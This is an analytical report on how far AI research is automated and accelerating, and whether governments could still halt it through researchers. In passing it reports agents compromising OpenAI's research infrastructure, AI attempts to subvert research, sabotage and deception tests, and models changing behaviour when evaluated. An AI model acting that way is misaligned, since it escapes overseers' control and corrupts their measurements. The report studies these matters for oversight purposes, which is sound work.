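| AI leads most projects | Could be close to zero | Much smaller teams may be enough |
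| Automated coder | Could be close to zero | Programmers are replaceable |
| Doubling of the pace | Anything from none to nearly all | Research is faster |
| Anthropic's entry-level threshold | Could be close to zero | Junior researchers are replaceable |
| Acceleration thresholds of the three companies | Anything from none to nearly all | Research is much faster |
| Google DeepMind's automation of any team | Probably a large share | Control through researchers is weak |
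| Full automation (Eth and Davidson) | Nearly all | Control through researchers is largely gone |
| AI builds its successor | All | Control through researchers is gone |

The upper rows still matter to a government watching for secret projects, because faster researchers can work in smaller teams. But an official who took a doubling of the pace as proof that a halt was no longer feasible might give up while an order to a few thousand people would still have worked.

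### Why "most research" can mislead

AI could do "most" AI research by task count and still be unable to continue it without people. For example, if AI did 57 of sixty tasks from Epoch AI's list perfectly and could not do the other three at all, it would do 95% of the research by task count. But progress would stop without people if it required all sixty tasks.

Uplift could be large at the same time. If the three remaining tasks used to take a tenth of the researchers' time, and AI now does everything else instantly, the researchers can do ten times as much work. They can't do more than that because the three tasks take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. The company could therefore truthfully report that AI does 95% of its research and has made it ten times faster, while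 still depending completely on its staff. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the bottlenecks.

AI would probably do the remaining tasks badly rather than not at all. Suppose the only one left is choosing which experiments to run, and AI's choices lead to an improvement a third as often as people's. With the same chips, AI alone would make about a third of the progress. The pace without people would then depend on how much worse AI's judgement was, which can't be worked out by counting the tasks AI can do.

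People disagree about how much that judgement matters. Anthropic grants that choosing problems may be the most important part of research, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods can teach it. But the company argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that researchers mostly spend the time between them scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If this is right, AI with poor judgement could sustain most of the pace of progress for a few years. Over a longer period, the lack of new ideas would presumably slow progress more. Judgement also matters more when chips are scarce, because each badly chosen experiment uses compute that a better one could have used.

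A task count can also make AI look further from replacing people than it is. Epoch AI observes that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can share results in another way. A list based on human work would still count memo-writing as a task that AI had not taken over. Epoch AI also warns that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, which the list would leave out completely.

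The categories can obscure whether AI is helping researchers or replacing them. Toner and colleagues deliberately do not separate the two when discussing partial automation, because people and AI contribute to the same pieces of work in complicated ways. That simplification is fair for studying how fast research is going, but someone planning a halt mainly needs to know which of the two is happening.

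### One threshold or a gradual loss

There are good practical reasons to want a single threshold. A treaty has to state what triggers it, and a law that applied by degrees as automation increased would be hard to enforce. A threshold agreed in advance is also harder for governments or companies to change once it becomes inconvenient.

One real change comes when AI reaches adequacy. Before then, research stops if all the people stop, however fast it was going. After that, a data centre with no researchers can make some progress. Planned Obsolescence describes this as an unprecedented leap, since no major sector of the economy has ever produced anything without people. A halt is an enforced stop, so restrictions on researchers alone would, strictly speaking, no longer achieve one.

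However, a data centre that advanced AI at 1% of the current pace would take a century to make a year's progress. A government could tolerate that for a long time, especially if it used the time to find the data centre. The damage grows with the pace, which could rise from 1% to 90% without any obvious break.

Control also starts to weaken before adequacy, because each gain in productivity reduces the number of people a secret project has to recruit. AI progress can also accelerate early. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. Epoch AI also notes that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation. These arguments about speed show that governments could have less time to use their control through researchers, but not that this control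 disappears early.

Forecasts for any single threshold also depend heavily on its wording. Cotra writes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Officials whose threshold was AI research continuing at 75% of its pace without people could be waiting years longer than officials who chose adequacy, even if they agreed about everything else.

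The gradual account fits the loss of control better, and a threshold is better understood as a decision about how much of that loss to accept. Parity is a stronger candidate for that threshold than full automation. At parity, sending every researcher home would slow AI progress to the pace that people alone used to set, but would not stop it. Cotra counts research as fully automated when AI alone would work at 75% of the pace of AI and people together. If the combined pace were 10 times the old human pace, AI alone would work at seven and a half times that old pace.

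A gradual loss could still happen quickly. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within one more year, because AI at parity would add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These are one forecaster's guesses, but if they are right, most of the loss would take less time than many treaty negotiations. She also doubts that anyone would notice the start. When AI could first barely manage research alone, companies would have no reason to hand the research over, because their own staff would still do it far better.

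## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures such as how long agents run and how often a person has to correct them. They did not report how fast AI research would go without people, which is harder to measure. A few outside researchers have come closer to measuring that pace by giving agents a real research problem and seeing how far they got.

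### Shares of code and hours of agent work

Companies measure how much of their code AI writes by counting the lines their programmers merge into the main codebase and attributing each line to a person or a model. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* reports that Claude's share at Anthropic was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 it was above 80%. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% of new code at Google. The two companies may not count the same things, so the gap does not show that Anthropic is closer to doing without its engineers.

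Anthropic's own numbers do not fit together well. The company reported an eightfold rise in the code that each contributor merges. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times as much as people wrote without AI. That is hard to believe of staff who had handed most of their coding to agents. If Claude wrote 90%, people wrote 0.8 times as much as before, which is more plausible, so the 80% figure probably misses some of Claude's lines.

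Readers can also misunderstand what the share measures. State of AI wrote its article to correct a post claiming that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", when the 80% referred to code, not engineers.

OpenAI measured agents' working time instead. Until June 2026 its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of a researcher, so on average each researcher had roughly one agent running day and night. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would be between six and 30 per researcher. Either Anthropic uses agents far more heavily or the two companies define a running agent differently. Slower agents also raise OpenAI's measure, because an agent that takes twice as long over a task adds twice as many hours.

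The kind of work the agents do in that time is more informative. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by the phases of research in Epoch AI's list of tasks, which run from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. The amount of text in every category grew between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities, but it is weak evidence. A plan may take one page and the code that carries it out thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all of it.

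OpenAI also gives a small example of agents taking over work that people had stopped doing, in troubleshooting, a narrow part of research. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Requests in one of the main support channels fell too, and as far as OpenAI knows they did not move to another channel run by people.

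### Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates whole tasks, so it measures AI's share of research more directly than a count of lines or hours. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated each task on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy).

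In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, which is level 4 on the scale, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude reached at least level 3, where it works under close human direction, in more than 90% of the work, so about two-thirds of the work was at exactly level 3. None was at level 5. By Anthropic's own rating, a person was still involved in every kind of task and closely directed Claude in most of them.

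Claude may have improved less than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. Because the scale has discrete levels, gradual improvement on a task doesn't show until the task reaches the next level. If a large group of tasks was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them to level 4 within a few months. For the same reason, the share could stall for a while even as Claude kept improving.

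Slack messages also leave out conversations in person, where researchers may make some of their most important choices. The task list dates from July, so if the company used it to rate February's work, it would leave out any task that had disappeared in between, perhaps because Claude had made it unnecessary.

Anthropic used its own models both to describe the work and to grade it, so an error common to Claude models could affect every rating. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor metrics such as this one. Ghaffary reports that the evaluators would see internal data comparable to what employees see. They could check whether a task belongs at level 4.

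Even accurate ratings could not show how fast research would go without people, because the index describes how Anthropic works now. At level 4, one task may have a supervisor who approves every result unchanged, while another might fail every time without its supervisor, and both count equally toward the 26%.

### How often people have to step in

OpenAI's figures for interventions come closer to distinguishing those two cases. The company used an AI classifier to examine the tasks that researchers gave agents between January and July 2026. It grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person, and recorded whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone had to intervene. Success rates generally rose in several groups, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

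Even if agents need human help on only a small share of tasks, the chance that they will need it at some point grows quickly over a long project. Suppose half of such tasks needed no help, which is slightly better than OpenAI found. Ten in a row would take one person one or two weeks, and agents would complete all ten without help about once in a thousand attempts (½¹⁰). This assumes that tasks fail independently and that the whole chain fails if an agent doesn't get help it needs. Agents might recover from some mistakes on their own. A company could also run a thousand attempts at once, but it would then need a way to recognise the one that worked.

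OpenAI's figure may overstate how independently agents work in some ways and understate it in others. It covers only tasks that succeeded, so the share of all tasks that agents finished alone must be lower. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which are probably common in open-ended research. But researchers may interrupt an agent out of impatience when it doesn't need help, and the figure counts a one-word nudge the same as a correction that saves the project. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. As those tasks grow more ambitious, the rate of intervention could stay level even while agents become much more capable.

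### Agents with a whole research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents work on entire research questions largely on their own. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent takes on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer or have seen it in training. The researchers who wrote the paper, who have already spent months on the same question, then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

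The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, which involved researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, which involved a researcher at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ too much from the data such a model normally handles.

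Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, chips for experiments, a computer with internet access, and several AI tools to review its drafts. The researchers who wrote the papers helped set budgets they thought sufficient. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a rewrite because the drafts were unreadable. They gave no hints about the research.

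Both sets of authors rejected the agents' papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on shifting data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

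The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven team members who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The research went wrong when the agents decided what to do after each experiment. Their first ideas resembled those the authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small datasets, many of them artificial or picked by hand, and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on shifting data tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but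 settled on one method after five.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and its objections included many that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a researcher might have started again. Both stopped after spending less than half of their budget for running the model. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which alone would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

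The AI reviewers were also too lenient. They mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, a recommendation both agents cited in their final reports. Grading a paper differs from rating how a task was done, but the leniency is a reason to have people check some of the ratings behind Anthropic's index.

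Ajeya Cotra guessed that agents working without people would look capable for days and get stuck within weeks. On these two questions, they got stuck within two days but kept working until the end. An official who watched only the machines would have seen this activity and could have missed the lack of progress.

The team made only five runs on two papers: two pilots, the two main runs, and a repeat of the question about shifting data, this time with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, though it found a real dataset to work with. Two failures are too few to establish a failure rate, because an agent able to answer a third of such questions would still fail on both papers 44% of the time.

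The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others could check their interpretation.

No human researchers attempted the questions under the same limits, which is a more serious gap for judging how fast research would go without people. The original researchers took much longer and used far more computing time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, since the agents did not use the time they had. That is persuasive about these agents, but it doesn't show how much faster or slower they work than people.

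The result may also be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the work with newer models and more papers. They do not know how much of the progress at frontier companies depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of it may come from improving a known score step by step. Agents have beaten human experts at that kind of work, for instance in speeding up the training of a small language model.

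### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and recommend that companies and outside groups start tracking them, with support from governments. They chose the metrics to cover both the extent of automation and its effects, including whether people can still oversee the work. They argue that the metrics are most useful together because no single one is reliable.

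| Metric | Who collects it, as far as published work shows |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on tests of research skills | Companies report them routinely |
| 2. People, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Researchers have run some related studies |
| 3. Whether oversight catches a model told to sabotage research | Researchers have run some related tests |
| 4. Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Many companies and outside groups |
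| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability | Outside researchers estimate it |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Anthropic has surveyed staff |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Absent from the September figures |
| 8. How researchers divide their time | Absent from the September figures |
| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of oversight | Absent from the September figures |
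| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert real research | OpenAI has described incidents but gives no rate |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outsiders can estimate the number |
| 12. How compute is divided among activities | Anthropic, for one week in July 2026 |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Absent from the September figures |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Absent from the September figures |

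Several of the missing metrics would help show how much of the research depends on people. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software. If staff spent most of their hours choosing experiments, that would suggest AI could not yet take over that task. If they spent most of their hours approving results without changing them, the company might already be able to do without those staff. A list of what AI may do unsupervised would help interpret Anthropic's index by showing where a rule keeps a person involved.

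Spending is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because compute's share of it can rise without any change in who does the research. If a company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on compute doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, compute's share rises from 75% to 86%. Chan and colleagues present a rising share only as a possible signal of automation.

If a company lost half its researchers and its models kept improving at the same rate on the same chips, outsiders would have good evidence that those researchers no longer determined the pace of progress. A falling headcount alone is weak evidence, because companies also cut staff to save money. Staff surveys are easy to run, but METR has found that people answering such surveys are poorly calibrated about their own productivity.

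By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had started to publish some of this, along with related figures such as the number of experiments each researcher runs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed a value at which any of these figures would trigger a limit. Officials therefore know that the share of work led by Claude has reached 26%, but they don't know what either company would do at 50% or 90%.

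### What a direct test would look like

The second metric on the list compares people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. It would measure both how much AI helps researchers and how fast research would go without them. Chan and colleagues describe it as moderately feasible but costly, mainly because it needs skilled human participants. They have sets of research tasks in mind, but to judge whether AI progress could still be halted, the test would have to be a whole research programme that agents continue by themselves.

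A company could choose a programme already under way, such as an effort to train models more cheaply, and copy everything the team works from, including its code, notes, data and models. The team would carry on as usual with its own agents, while other agents continued from the copy with the same number of chips but no human input. Nobody would set them new tasks, approve their results or choose between their ideas. Technicians could replace broken hardware, and a safety team could stop the test at any time but not steer it.

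The test would need to last for months, and measurement should begin only after the agents have used up the ideas they inherited from people. A company could judge when that happens by checking how many of the agents' experiments still come from the inherited notes.

Chan and colleagues' metric of compute efficiency could serve as the score. Suppose that over three months the team with its agents halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, while the agents alone reduce it by a tenth. Gains of this kind multiply, so their logarithms should be compared. The agents alone therefore make ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln(2) = 0.105 ÷ 0.693, or about 15%, of the team's progress. Cotra's definition of full automation requires at least 75% on the same measure.

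One trial would not be enough, since a single lucky idea could decide it. The agents might also learn to raise the score without improving the models, so the final measurement should use tests they have never seen. Chan and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, which would be a problem if governments meant to rely on the result. An outside body with the kind of access METR had when it assessed acceleration at Anthropic could at least confirm that nobody had helped the agents.

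Making the test safe is harder. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A company that left agents unsupervised for months would have to isolate them from other systems and probably from the internet. That isolation might also slow their research, and the test would then understate how much research less cautious people could get from the same models.

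The closest existing experiments are much shorter. The nine agents in Anthropic's safety experiment each worked for about 90 hours, and people supplied both the problem and a numerical score. Kirgis and colleagues removed the score and let agents work for six days, but people still chose the question. Other projects have had AI produce whole papers and sent them to reviewers who did not know their origin. One of three manuscripts by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop. But a developer can submit many such papers and report only the successes, and reviewers' decisions depend partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

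Companies could get a rough answer sooner from records they already hold. Their agents' logs record when a person last gave an instruction, so a company could have experts grade samples of the work the agents did one hour, one day and one week later. If the value of the work fell to nothing within days, ordering staff to stop work would still halt the research. If it hardly fell, the company would have a strong reason to run the full test.

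## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether that will feed on itself

A company could hand most of its research to agents and still improve its models no faster than before. To find out whether progress is accelerating, someone has to measure how quickly capability rises from one model to the next. Anyone planning a halt also needs to know whether an acceleration will fade or build, because that could determine whether governments face slightly better models or vastly better ones after two years of negotiation.

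### What METR measured at Anthropic

The fullest evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. METR's list of what Anthropic shared, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes data on pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic also shared the compute used for each part of training, the test scores of unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff. METR takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies have given it access to their models.

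METR's main public figure, that AI progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score per model. No model has taken every test, so the method puts models on one scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's index is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

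To detect a change of pace, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. If the score rose by 10 points a year before the bend and by 19 afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. METR's 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

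The Indian Express reports that METR saw scores for three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. These scores matter a great deal because without them, Mowshowitz explains, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, he thinks the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

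A one-off gain and a lasting change of pace look the same until later models arrive. Models 2, 3 and 4 continued the steeper line, which favours a lasting change, but they are only three models over a few months. Ord's 1.4 also lies just below METR's interval. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic did not redact. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of tests and some models left out, and almost every version gave a pace of about twice the old one.

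The result also depends on the starting period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, and METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up or may have tuned its models less to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

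Public scores had sped up once before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were doing very little research then. A new way of training models can therefore make scores rise faster, so the speedup in Anthropic's scores does not by itself show that AI caused it.

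All these scores come from tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. The index could also miss real gains. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics have risen only a little faster than before, while AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

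Revenue offers a check that does not depend on tests, but the combined revenue of several companies can speed up even if none of them grows faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

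### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025. Compute that grows at a constant rate can explain why scores rise, but not why they began to rise faster.

METR also considered a burst of hiring, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. 80,000 Hours reports that any of these may have started the acceleration, but none explains why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that its contribution has grown over time. METR is very uncertain about the 80% figure, and most of the evidence behind it is redacted.

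The evidence that is still public is suggestive. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Researchers in several areas told METR that AI had sped up their work, and one described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." This could plausibly speed up research whose results are easy to check, but it would help much less where each idea needs a large training run.

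In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR called this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company equally. METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company framed them.

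Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, overall progress would speed up by less than that. Redwood Research guessed that researchers' labour must go five times as fast for overall progress to double. If the same relationship holds at higher speeds, a sixfold gain would make progress 2.2 times as fast and a twelvefold gain 2.9 times as fast. The polls would then fall within METR's range, though near the top of it.

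In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs, in several parts of the training process, that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

METR's two central numbers also give a rough estimate of uplift. If the old rate of progress is 1, the current rate is 1.9. AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so the company would be moving at about 1.18 without AI. Uplift is then 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, so AI would not yet have doubled the rate of progress even though progress was nearly twice as fast as in the past.

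### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

That gap bears on a question that Anthropic and outsiders disagreed on for several months. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Crossing it commits the company to protect its models better against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely, but not to stop that development.

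In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covered events only up to 15 July. But it contained a sign of rapid improvement in the results of a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

METR reviewed the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". When METR ran the calculation on Anthropic's private numbers, it got 1.97. If that number describes the same period, Anthropic's public statement was literally accurate but misleading.

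Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. They appear in its system cards, the documents in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 as putting the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models.

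| When | Who judged, and where | Estimate or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August, covering events to 15 July | Anthropic, risk report | Less than 2 |
| September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Before METR's report | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| 2 November | Anthropic, first amended prospectus | May "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, assessment of Anthropic | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
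| 9 November | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, second amended prospectus | Threshold met |

The estimates rise from 1.5 to 1.9, but METR's interval covers all of them, so the rise doesn't show that progress was still accelerating within the autumn. The method can't show this either, because it fits only one bend. It would find a bend whether the rate of progress had doubled once in October 2025 and then held steady or had increased a little every month.

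When METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but wrote that her colleagues had done the investigation. Five days later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion on different grounds. In a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner sees no contradiction with the Mythos 5.2 card, published the day before the filing, because the card covered one model and the filing covered where the company's research was heading.

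The policy's wording allows this. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the safeguards apply when the company observes or anticipates a doubling of the reference pace. If the comparison is with the past, METR's 1.9 is close enough to 2 that the dispute is about rounding. If it is with the same company working without AI, the estimate of 1.6 falls short. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it.

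McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The 10 November filing disclosed where the company stood, but the only next step it described was evaluating the implications.

Crossing the threshold shows that the company expects progress to get faster still. An official should not treat it as a sign that a halt has become infeasible, because the threshold concerns the speed of progress and not who does the research.

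### When acceleration sustains itself

If the pace doubles, progress could continue at the new speed, or it could enter a loop in which each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Whether the loop occurs depends on a quantity that Forethought calls r.

Let software efficiency mean the amount of useful research that the same chips can do. Let cumulative research input mean all the research effort so far, added up over time, so that 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100 people working for a year. Then r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative input doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

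1. For software efficiency to double, cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1, input has to double. If r is 0.5, input has to quadruple.
2. Every doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, because good ideas get harder to find.
3. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month.
4. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

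If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates without any new chips. If r is below 1, they get longer and the acceleration dies out, even though AI does all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that r stays constant.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
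| 0.5 | 2.00 | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

Human population has behaved like a system with r above 1. Forethought notes that it took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, because more people meant more farmers and more inventors of better ways to farm. As a technology nears its physical limits, r falls below 1 and growth slows again. The last row of the table therefore describes a temporary acceleration, and nobody knows how long it would last.

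Some estimates of r for software are above 1 and others are below. Epoch AI estimated r in several fields from how much efficiency researchers gained for their effort, and found about 1.4 for training image-recognition models, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Each doubling would take an AI system 1.19 times as long as the last if its r matched that of computer chess, and 0.82 times as long if it matched that of image recognition.

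These figures count only gains in efficiency. Better software also gives AI new capabilities, which raises r, while a shortage of compute for experiments lowers it. Forethought cites Davidson and Houlden's (2025) estimate of r, which accounts for both effects, as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson give a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limits on experiments. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software alone would sustain acceleration if nobody acts to slow it.

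The odds of acceleration rise if AI also improves the chips, because the r values of separate loops add up. Forethought estimates an r of around 4 for chip design, so chip design and software together would easily exceed 1 even if software's r were only 0.5. Forethought puts the odds at about 75% for those two loops together, and about 90% if robots also build the chip factories. Both cases require new chips, so a halt that cut off the supply would leave software as the only loop.

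### What could hold the loop back

The derivation assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Tom Davidson listed several reasons for doubt in a 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. Among them are that discoveries become harder to make, that companies have to train new models from scratch, and that experiments use a lot of compute. He thought none of the reasons was decisive.

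The role of experiments is the most disputed. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra AI researchers only lengthen the queue for chips. If researchers can think harder before each experiment, or learn as much from smaller ones, their labour can replace some of the compute. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

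The next table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew while compute stayed fixed, in a standard model that gives the two inputs equal weight at the start.

| Growth in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times as fast | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Without limit | 2 | 16 | No ceiling |

If labour is ten times as productive, all three cases give a research speed within or close to METR's range of 1.3 to 3. We therefore can't tell from today's data which column Anthropic is in, even though the speed of research would eventually double in one column and grow without limit in another.

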